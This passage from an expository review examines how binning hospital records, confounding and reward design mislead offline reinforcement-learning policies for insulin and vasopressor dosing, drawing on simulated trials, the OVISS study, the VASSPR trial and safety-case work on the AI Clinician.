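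They then binned the records with the one-step shift already applied. Whenever a reading and the response to it fell in the same window, the shift put the reading after the response. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs even with one-hour windows, and the share rose with longer windows. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window about 94%. Shorter windows help only when they are short compared with the time staff take to react.

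Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, because a dangerous low and a later high can average to a normal value. When a window contained several insulin changes, only one appeared in the data.

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) had already identified this kind of error as a form of confounding. Confounding usually occurs because the record lacks the doctor's reason for a treatment, but with binning, the record may have contained the reason before the researchers averaged the data.

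An invented example shows how badly averaging can mislead. Of 200 patients with the same average blood pressure, 100 had a brief, severe drop in pressure and 100 were steady. Doctors give a vasopressor to 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. The drug cuts mortality from 60% to 40% in patients who had a drop, and makes no difference to steady patients, of whom 10% die either way. Of the 100 treated patients, 37 die: 36 who had a drop and one who was steady. Of the 100 untreated patients, 15 die: 6 who had a drop and 9 who were steady. Because the two groups have the same average pressure, an analysis using only that average would make a helpful drug seem to more than double mortality.

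Schulam and Saria produced such a reversal in a simulation. They simulated a spring subject to random disturbances and made an intervention more likely when recent readings were low. They then gave several statistical models every correct parameter except the effect of the intervention. The models that averaged readings over windows of 20 or 25 time steps, but kept the exact times of the interventions, estimated an effect in the wrong direction. A model that also kept the exact times of the readings recovered the right one. The error disappeared when the interventions didn't depend on the readings, as one would expect if confounding had caused it.

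### A trial in virtual patients

To test how binning affects a finished policy, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as a substitute for animal studies. Their version had 30 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test.

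The simulator updates a patient's glucose every ten minutes. The policy receives the glucose value, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last observation, and it sets a new insulin rate. An episode lasts 48 hours, but ends early with a large penalty if glucose drops below 10 mg/dL or exceeds 600 mg/dL. The reward is higher when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

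The researchers changed the simulator so that each decision stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. To stand in for a doctor, they trained an RL program in the simulator and stopped at a version that achieved 70% to 80% of its best performance, which left room for other policies to improve on it. This version generated 10 million ten-minute steps of records for them to study.

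The researchers made four datasets from these records. One kept the real decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour became six decisions. The other two used windows of two and four hours, with the one-step shift. The researchers trained three algorithms 50 times each on every dataset. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded doses. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning search for better doses while staying close to those in the data.

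The two Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the stand-in doctor when they learned from the real decision times. Performance dropped with ten-minute decisions, further with two-hour windows, and was lowest with four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the stand-in doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. The 60% is measured on a reward scale where random dosing scores 0 and the best observed policy scores 1, so it doesn't translate directly into harm to patients.

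Behavioural cloning often drove glucose to an extreme, which ended nearly every episode early when the policy was trained on binned data. Behavioural cloning never uses the reward, so a badly chosen reward can't explain the failure. Dosing insulin by faithfully copying the binned records was dangerous in itself.

The ten-minute dataset involved no averaging, so averaging can't explain its weaker results. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate. When a two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, the policy has twelve chances to make a mistake that moves the patient into a state the records don't cover, where further mistakes are likely.

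### Why the off-policy evaluation missed the fault

In a real project, researchers would have to judge these policies from the records. Frost and colleagues did this too, using fitted Q-evaluation. This method trains a model to predict the total reward a patient in a given state would go on to collect under the new policy, whereas importance sampling reweights the outcomes of past patients.

The model starts with arbitrary predictions and improves them one step at a time. For each recorded state $s$, dose $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it computes a target:

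$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is the dose that the new policy would give next, and $Q$ is the model's current prediction of the reward from then on. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 220 receives more insulin, scores −1 and moves to 150. If the model predicts 5 more points from 150 under the new policy and there is no discounting, the target is −1 + 5 = 4. The model adjusts its predictions towards all such targets. Repeating this process many times makes the predictions for earlier states reflect later rewards. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients' starting states.

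*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) compared four evaluation methods on a sepsis treatment task and found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked candidate policies best. But a method can rank policies correctly and still score them all too high.

In the diabetes trial, its predictions for the Q-learning policies were fairly accurate on the original data and on the ten-minute data. On binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the policies achieved. Anyone relying on those predictions would have chosen policies that were no better than the stand-in doctor, or worse.

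The method assumes that each recorded step accurately shows what a dose did. If the binned data show the wrong consequences, the learning algorithm selects doses that exploit them, and the evaluation model predicts success because it learned from the same errors. Testing on new patients doesn't help if their records are binned the same way. The researchers' predictions for the starting states of unseen patients were still far too high.

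More data won't solve the problem either. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when it is safe to merge different patient histories into one record. Their result covers a single decision and uses the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing a treatment to the doctors' probability. Merging is safe only if this ratio is the same for every history in the record. In the example of 200 patients, a policy that treats everyone has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for patients with a fall and 1/0.1, or 10, for steady patients. The policy's true mortality is 25%, but the merged data give an estimate of 37%, and would still do so with 200 million patients.

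### Models with variable decision intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real decision times and using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the standard RL model in which an action can last for any length of time. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients visit a clinic at irregular intervals, staff measure how readily their blood clots, and the patients take the chosen dose until the next visit. A dose taken for two weeks and a dose taken for two months are each one decision, but the model shouldn't treat them as equally long.

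If an action $a$ lasts for $k$ time steps, its value is

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho+\gamma^{k}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the discounted sum of all rewards during those $k$ steps and $s'$ is the state at the next decision. Take a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes and a reward of 1 for each ten minutes in range. A rate held for ten minutes earns 1, and later rewards count for 99% of their value. A rate held for two hours earns about 11.4, and later rewards count for about 89%. A standard model that treated both as single steps would apply the same discount to each.

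Fatemi and colleagues adapted three existing offline algorithms in this way. In a small test problem with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. Such methods remain rare in medicine. In the review by Frost and colleagues, seven studies did not resample their data. Three of these had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one, also on warfarin, modelled the intervals explicitly.

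Using $\rho$ is difficult because it requires the rewards between decisions, and clinics don't measure a patient's blood between visits. Fatemi and colleagues estimated the missing values by linear interpolation between measurements. Frost and colleagues avoided this problem because the diabetes simulator supplied a glucose value every ten minutes, but a hospital that measures glucose every few hours would still face it.

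Natural decision times in the training data also seem to matter when the policy will control an automatic pump on a fixed schedule rather than advise clinicians. Frost and colleagues tested their policies in a second version of the simulator that required a decision every ten minutes, and the Q-learning policies trained on the original records again performed best.

### How far the result applies

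The simulated trial was a harsh test of binning. Decisions lasted about 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged nearly four of them. The policy also had only a few measurements, which Frost and colleagues acknowledge may have made it more sensitive to lost information. A sepsis policy with dozens of variables might use a raised lactate as a sign that blood pressure had recently fallen.

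The random timing was also unrealistic. Nurses return sooner to patients who worry them, so the intervals in real records carry information about the patient. Binning discards that information, so its effects could be worse with real records than in the trial. But a policy that learns from natural intervals could come to rely on the staff's habits and fail at a hospital where staff work differently.

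The trial tested only algorithms that learn values or doses directly from the data, whereas the AI Clinician worked from estimated transition probabilities. Binning also distorts such estimates, but the 60% figure doesn't measure that distortion.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays and found much smaller differences. Sun and Tang used the one-step shift and gave 100 points for survival, so the doctors' score of 94.09 is close to the percentage of patients who survived. On test data in four-hour windows, policies trained with the four window sizes scored between 94.4 and 94.9. On one-hour test data, the scores ranged from 93.3 to 97.6, but the highest score had an effective sample size of only 26. They conclude that, under one of the two training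 methods they tried, windows of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

These findings don't contradict the simulated trial, because the two studies compared different things. Sun and Tang had no policy trained on the original times, and one-hour windows had already reversed most of the pairs in the insulin records. They also scored their policies on binned records. When they tested a one-hour policy on four-hour data, it could make only one choice per window. They repeated that choice for all four hours, which removed any advantage from reacting sooner. Small differences on this test can't show that binning does little harm.

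Their results do show that shortening the windows to reduce timing errors leaves researchers with less evidence for evaluating the resulting policy by importance sampling. Shorter windows mean more decisions per patient, so a policy has more chances to differ from the doctors. Among the candidate policies, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour windows but only about 80 with one-hour windows.

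### Timing errors without a clinician's check

In decision support, a clinician can catch many of these errors by looking at the monitor, which shows the information that the training data lost. If the software recommends a vasopressor while the blood pressure is 76, a doctor can see that the patient doesn't need it. If the software recommends nothing because its last summary looked normal, a nurse who sees the pressure drop to 52 will act anyway.

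An automatic system that has learned the wrong relation between pressure and dose would act on it at every decision. Limits on dose size may not help, because a dose of ordinary size can still come at the wrong time. Frequent measurement helps only if the policy responds correctly to the readings. The virtual patients had no clinician to overrule the policy, so the losses in the simulated trial reflect automatic treatment more closely than advice to a doctor.

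The misleading evaluation is also more dangerous in this setting, because developers might use it to argue that a policy no longer needs a clinician's approval for each dose. In shadow mode, researchers can check the policy without relying on the binned records. They can compare each recommended dose with the monitor reading at that minute and look for vasopressors recommended after blood pressure had already recovered.

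## OVISS: when to start vasopressin in septic shock

Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock. If blood pressure stays low as the dose rises, international guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone the body makes but tends to run short of in septic shock. Vasopressin constricts blood vessels through a different receptor, so patients who get it usually need less norepinephrine, which at high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm and damage its muscle. But vasopressin can also cut off blood flow to the fingers or the gut. Doctors often give it at a fixed dose, so the remaining decision is when to start it, and the guidelines give no threshold established by trials.

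In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used RL to learn from hospital records when to start vasopressin. Each hour, the resulting rule recommends whether to start the drug in a patient already on norepinephrine. It doesn't cover what dose to give or when to stop.

### A smaller learning problem

The AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations up to 18 times, which allows more than 10²⁵ courses of treatment. In OVISS, courses differ only in the hour vasopressin starts. The records covered at most 120 hours per patient, so there are 121 possible courses, including never starting it. With so few possible courses, many more past patients will have received the same treatment they would have received under a new rule.

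Exact matches were still uncommon. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 got it in the hour the rule advised. At most 16% of the external patients received exactly the course the rule would have chosen, assuming that every patient for whom the rule never advised the drug also went without it. That upper limit is far higher than the 0.6% (25 of 3,855 patients) that Gottesman and colleagues found for a sepsis policy similar to the AI Clinician.

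The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and used another 628 from the same hospitals for internal validation. External validation used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals: 3,056 from MIMIC-IV (one hospital), 910 from eICU, a public database (208 hospitals), and 6,251 from a health system in Pennsylvania (18 hospitals). The external test was less broad than the hospital count suggests, because the eICU hospitals averaged about four patients each and the Pennsylvania system supplied 61% of the patients.

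### What earned points

The AI Clinician's reward depended on survival alone. OVISS added hourly rewards. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive care doctors, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low mean pressure rises to 65 mmHg or more within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
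| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |

SOFA rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so viewed from the first hour, a death at hour 120 counts as a loss of only about 6 points. A single hour that earns all four rewards for short-term improvement gains the same number of points. The Bottom Line points out another odd consequence. If only the points for survival and death count, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

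Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and both effects increase the reward whether or not the patient lives longer. They may increase it again through SOFA, whose circulation score depends on blood pressure and vasopressor dose. If a patient loses blood flow to a finger, the reward falls only if the injury also affects one of the listed measures. The reward therefore favors recommending vasopressin often.

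The learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, is closely related to the fitted Q-evaluation used in the diabetes simulator, but it assumes that each later step will follow the best available action rather than a fixed policy. The Bottom Line objects that this version did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. The problem is smaller than it was for the AI Clinician because there are only two actions. However, doctors would hardly ever have started vasopressin in some patients, so the predicted benefit for those patients is an extrapolation.

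### Vasopressin for almost everyone

In the external data, the rule would have treated nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
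| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The rule would change who gets vasopressin more than when they get it. Doctors never gave the drug to nearly three quarters of the patients for whom the rule advised it. Because the medians describe different groups of patients, the one-hour difference between them doesn't mean that the same patients would simply be treated an hour sooner.

The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% to 89% of patients, depending on the dataset, while doctors gave it to 20% to 49%. The rule's consistency could mean that it carries over well to new hospitals, or that it makes few distinctions between patients and comes close to recommending vasopressin within a few hours for nearly everyone.

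The researchers first scored the rule with weighted importance sampling, the method used for the AI Clinician. The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 patients from the Californian hospitals where the rule was learned, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), an interval too wide to show whether the rule or the doctors did better. The differences are in reward points and can't be read as lives saved.

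The headline result came from a separate analysis of deaths, which found lower adjusted odds of death in hospital in hours when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

### Adjusting for how sick patients were

Kalimouttou and colleagues used inverse probability weighting to correct for doctors' tendency to give vasopressin to sicker patients. Suppose doctors start vasopressin in one of every five patients with a certain blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose. Each patient who starts it counts as five, and each who doesn't counts as 1.25. The two groups then have the same total weight, and the recorded measurements no longer predict who gets the drug. The researchers repeated this hour by hour because the patient's condition and the decision keep changing.

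The method can balance only factors that the records contain. Kalimouttou and colleagues name two important factors that are missing, the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. An invented example shows how much such a gap could matter. Of 1,600 patients, half have an abscess drained early. Mortality is 30% with early drainage and 50% without it, and the timing of vasopressin doesn't affect any patient's outcome. Teams that drain abscesses early also tend to start vasopressin early, so treatment agrees with the rule in 500 of the 800 patients drained early but only 300 of the other 800.

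| | Drained early | Drained late | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment agreed with the rule | 500 patients, 150 deaths | 300 patients, 150 deaths | 300 of 800 (37.5%) |
| Treatment differed from the rule | 300 patients, 90 deaths | 500 patients, 250 deaths | 340 of 800 (42.5%) |

The odds ratio is (300/500) ÷ (340/460), or 0.81. A useless rule would have produced the OVISS result.

Kalimouttou and colleagues list increased vigilance and closer monitoring among the ways that earlier vasopressin might improve outcomes. But if attentive teams both start vasopressin early and save more patients by other means, that is confounding, and adopting the rule wouldn't make a hospital's team more attentive. Decisions to stop treatment could have a similar effect. When a family chooses comfort care, the rule may still advise vasopressin, but the doctor won't give it, and the patient's death makes disagreeing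 with the rule look worse.

de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, reports a similar association for a different rule. One hospital's protocol told doctors to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms/kg/min, and not before. Among 155 patients, the adjusted odds of death were 2.27 times as high (1.08 to 4.85) when care departed from the protocol. Yet at least half of the starts that OVISS advises would break it, since their median norepinephrine dose was 0.20. The studies don't contradict each other outright, because two thirds of the departures were failures to start at the higher dose. But when following either of two different rules goes with survival, part of the explanation may be that well-organised care follows rules. The patients who started too early by the protocol also had more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat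 (47% against 13%), though there were only 19 of them.

### How strong a hidden factor would need to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues summarised the risk of hidden confounding with an E-value. This is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to produce the whole result by itself. If $R$ is the risk ratio, inverted where necessary so that it is above 1, then

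$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, which inverts to 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, the value the researchers report. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a factor of that strength would be enough to make the result compatible with no benefit.

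Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the factor as one that raises both mortality and adherence to the rule by more than 45%. Such a factor would hide a benefit. A factor that creates a false benefit has to make adherence more likely and death less likely, as early drainage does in the example. The example needed ratios of 1.67 because the factor was evenly split among the patients, and 1.46 is the minimum under the most favourable conditions. Associations of this size are quite believable in septic shock.

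The researchers also ran two checks in which they expected to find nothing. In the first, agreement with the rule didn't clearly predict death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one, so this check would miss confounding by severity. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock, which had no clear association with mortality either (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is a strange choice for a check expected to find nothing, because it tests a real treatment that closely resembles the learned rule's advice. If early vasopressin saves lives in most patients, some benefit should have appeared.

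Other variations weakened the main finding. Adding hospital and unit characteristics moved the Pennsylvania odds ratio to 0.87, with an interval that just includes 1. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association also lost statistical significance with two-hour windows or equal weights for the parts of the reward. None of these changes is extreme, and doctors have no clinical reason to prefer one-hour windows or three points for a SOFA improvement.

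### Confounding inside the reward

The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* traced an apparent gain to the severity of illness reflected in its reward, a fault that an E-value can't detect. In its main analysis of 44,894 patients, fitted Q-evaluation scored the learned policy 0.0101 higher than the doctors (p = 0.0002). The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

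*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* predicted each patient's disability from information that predated treatment, then rewarded only the difference between prediction and outcome, to separate the effect of treatment from severity. Under the original reward, a patient with a mild stroke who ends with a disability score of 1 looks better than a patient with a severe stroke who ends with a 3. If the predicted scores were 1 and 4, the new reward credits only the second patient's treatment. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) after the study applied this correction to the final outcome and to early deterioration. When the outcome was disability after a year, correcting the final reward reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

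The correction may remove some real benefit (up to 27%, by the study's estimate), but too little to explain the drop. Even the original gain was only about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

The study reports an E-value of 18.37 for that original gain. This number deserves little weight, although the study notes that a reader might find it reassuring. The calculation divides the gain by its standard error, so a trivial effect gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise. The value isn't comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS.

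OVISS rewarded survival and improvement in organ function without subtracting the result expected from each patient's initial condition. A similar fault could therefore have affected the learned rule and its 31-point advantage. It wouldn't directly produce the odds ratio of 0.81, which comes from a separate regression on deaths. Unrecorded differences between patients matter more for that ratio.

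### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment removes these differences on average, and two large trials of vasopressin predate OVISS. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, VASST, published in 2008, compared low-dose vasopressin with higher doses of norepinephrine in 778 patients and found no significant difference in mortality. Patients with less severe shock, on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, seemed to benefit, but the evidence that the effect differed with severity was weak (p = 0.10). For a 75 kg person, that threshold is 0.20 micrograms/kg/min, the same as the median in OVISS. According to Critical Care Reviews, patients normally had to be on norepinephrine for at least six hours before joining, so VASST provides little evidence about starting vasopressin at four hours.

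VANISH tested vasopressin early, as a replacement for norepinephrine. Medical Xpress' *Study compares treatments to improve kidney outcomes for patients with septic shock* (2016) reports no significant difference in mortality and no gain in days free of kidney failure, although the confidence interval did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. In OVISS, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). An effect that large is hard to reconcile with VANISH, which is another reason to suspect that the adjustment in OVISS was incomplete.

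Unlike those two trials, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) compared starting times for vasopressin as a second drug. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms/kg/min of norepinephrine and starting it at 0.4. The first month's strategy was chosen at random. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

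No learned policy was involved. A clinician ordered vasopressin in advance and specified the threshold in the order, and the bedside nurse started the drug when the dose reached that threshold. Clinicians could choose another threshold or leave the drug out. They therefore approved the rule beforehand instead of approving treatment at the moment it began, but a person at the bedside still applied the rule.

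The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants, but most hospitals enrolled patients for longer than planned. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that starting vasopressin earlier brought no benefit in 3,959 patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) adds that neither mortality nor the other outcomes improved.

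The doctors in OVISS started vasopressin at a median of 0.37, close to the trial's higher threshold, and the learned rule started it at 0.20, between the two thresholds. If the rule's apparent benefit came from giving vasopressin earlier and to more patients, the trial's results should have favored the lower threshold, but they didn't.

The trial could still have missed a modest benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned to enroll 2,050 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. With 3,959 patients and the same assumptions, the detectable difference is roughly 4 points. They expected about 30% of patients never to reach the lower threshold, so the choice of strategy couldn't affect those patients. Applying the OVISS odds ratio to the other 70%, whose expected mortality was 40%, gives an overall reduction of about 3.5 points. The reduction would be smaller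 still because clinicians were free to depart from the strategy.

VASSPR also can't show whether the learned rule picks the right patients. Its thresholds use only the vasopressor dose, while the OVISS rule relies most on time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. Some patients may benefit from an early start while others are harmed, and a trial of one threshold against another would average the two effects. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, which had worse results than the doctors' actual practice. But all three started vasopressin late: one at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, one at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 micrograms/kg/min, and one at a low blood pressure at least 12 hours into shock. None used a low dose threshold like the one in VASSPR.

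A trial of the learned rule would have to show its advice for some patients, chosen at random, and withhold it for the others. Hospitals already have the means to do this. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, planned for 300 patients, in which software inside the electronic record assigns patients to an early or a standard start. In a trial of the learned rule, it would be worth adding a third group treated at a low fixed threshold. The rule advises vasopressin for 87% of patients, so a benefit over usual care wouldn't show that its hourly calculations do better than a fixed threshold.

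## Safety requirements written for the AI Clinician

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better on average under a learned rule. Rare but dangerous recommendations may hardly change that average, so engineers in many industries also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building safety cases for software that learns from data. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies part of this method to the AI Clinician, which learned sepsis doses from hospital records. Several of the AI Clinician's developers took part in this work.

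### From hazard to requirement to evidence

AMLAS starts from hazards, which are ways the system could contribute to harm. One hazard in sepsis is blood pressure that stays low until organs fail. The software can contribute to it by recommending no treatment for a patient whose pressure is already very low. Engineers turn that failure into a requirement they can check, for example that the software must not withhold both fluid and vasopressors when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. They measure how often the software breaks the requirement and write out the argument connecting the measurements to the hazard, including its assumptions. If the software fails, they change the data, the model or the requirement.

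The method divides this work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A full application produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or testing in hospitals, so their study supplies only part of a safety case.

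Requirements also depend on who checks the output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of cancer screening software, where the acceptable error rate depends partly on how closely a clinician checks the results. They add that engineers should allow for automation bias when they rely on these checks. A requirement written for decision support may therefore be too lenient for automatic treatment.

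Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, in which developers can compare each output with a correct answer. There is no such answer for a dose, and its effects appear over many later steps. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the method to RL and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. They required the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials and to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in the zones. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, it reached the goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in the zones, so it failed both requirements. Tests of a dosing policy should likewise focus on patients for whom a wrong dose would be most dangerous.

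### Four hazardous scenarios

Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis but agree that some doses are dangerous for some patients. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to define four such situations, which involve giving too little or too much of each drug.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made that choice |
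|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean pressure of 55 mmHg or less and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Mean pressure of 75 mmHg or more, central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

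Doctors use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a guide to how much fluid is in the circulation, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor one. The blood pressure limits are also debatable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of limits.

In scenarios A and C, more than half of the doctors' choices count as hazardous. Either doctors often neglect very low blood pressure, or the definitions include many reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues found that the patients left untreated in scenario A tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have deliberately tolerated a low pressure. In scenario B, a doctor may want a high pressure to protect the brain after a haemorrhage. Some patients in comfort care also remained in the records, and doctors may have chosen not to treat their low pressure.

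### Testing and retraining the system

The data contained 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Doctors made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of them, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did significantly better than the doctors in every scenario except C, where the difference could have been due to chance.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the definitions, and retrained the system. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because the penalty discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

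The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. One of the figures may be a misprint, or some decisions may have been counted in two scenarios, since a patient in scenario C who gets no vasopressor is usually in scenario A as well. The discrepancy matters because the original and retrained policies differ by only 1,150 decisions.

The statistical test makes the results look more certain than they are. It treats all decisions as independent, but a patient whose blood pressure stays low contributes many similar decisions. The researchers also counted the retrained policy's errors on its own training data, where it is likely to do better than on new patients.

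The counts also cover only situations that the doctors' treatment had produced. A patient in scenario D, for instance, has already accumulated ten litres of fluid under the doctors' care. A system that treated patients by itself would produce different situations, and the counts don't show how often it would choose a hazardous dose in them.

Even if the counts are accurate, most of the hazardous choices remained after retraining. The new policy still made one about once in every 52 decisions, and an automatic system would carry out all of them.

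### Why the penalty left so many hazardous choices

The penalty only makes a hazardous choice less attractive. The original system scored +100 for survival and −100 for death. Festor and colleagues describe the survival reward only as positive or negative, but their results fit the same scale. If $p$ is the estimated chance of survival and $k$ the number of hazardous choices, the expected total without discounting is

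$$100p-100(1-p)-30k=200p-100-30k$$

The penalty for one hazardous choice is 30 points, and each percentage point of survival adds 2. The policy will therefore make the hazardous choice if it appears to raise survival by more than 15 percentage points. With the original discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps remaining, the threshold is about 17 percentage points.

A real benefit that large would be remarkable, but confounding can easily create a false one. Suppose doctors leave the healthier patients with low pressure untreated, so 20% of untreated patients die, compared with 40% of treated patients. Withholding treatment then appears to raise survival by 20 percentage points. That is worth 40 points of reward, so the policy would still withhold treatment despite the penalty.

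Grouping patients into states can weaken the penalty further. If the new version, like the original, gave one recommendation to all patients in a state, and a tenth of the patients in some state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment there would be only 3 points. An apparent survival gain of 1.5 percentage points would offset this penalty.

With a much larger penalty, a few hazardous choices would outweigh the patient's survival. Penalties add up over a stay, and even at 30 points each, seven hazardous choices total 210 points, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death. For a patient with a brain haemorrhage who needs high blood pressure, the policy might then avoid the penalties even if the patient would die as a result. Festor and colleagues chose 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy, not as a clinical judgement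 of how harmful each choice is.

### Implausible estimates of benefit

Festor and colleagues concluded that the system had become safer without becoming much less effective. They based this on off-policy evaluation, which gave median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors.

On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means about one patient in 400 dies. A value of 0 means half of the doctors' patients died, three times the 16.4% hospital mortality in the AI Clinician's external test. Follow-up to 90 days would add some deaths, but probably too few to explain the gap. The value of 99.5 is also hard to reconcile with a discount factor of 0.99, because a patient who survives after 14 steps would earn only 87 points. Either the evaluation didn't use that discount, or patients with very short stays dominated it.

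The researchers recalculated the original policy's value on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the middle half of the results all rounded to 99.5. Importance sampling can produce such close agreement when nearly all the weight falls on patients who survived, so the agreement doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is accurate. The retrained policy's lower score is also weak evidence of how much performance was lost by making the policy safer, because its reward included the new penalties. Festor and colleagues point this out, and say their approach is necessary but not sufficient.

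### Constraints learned in training

Another approach is to keep the safety limit separate from the reward. The learner then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le \bar c$$

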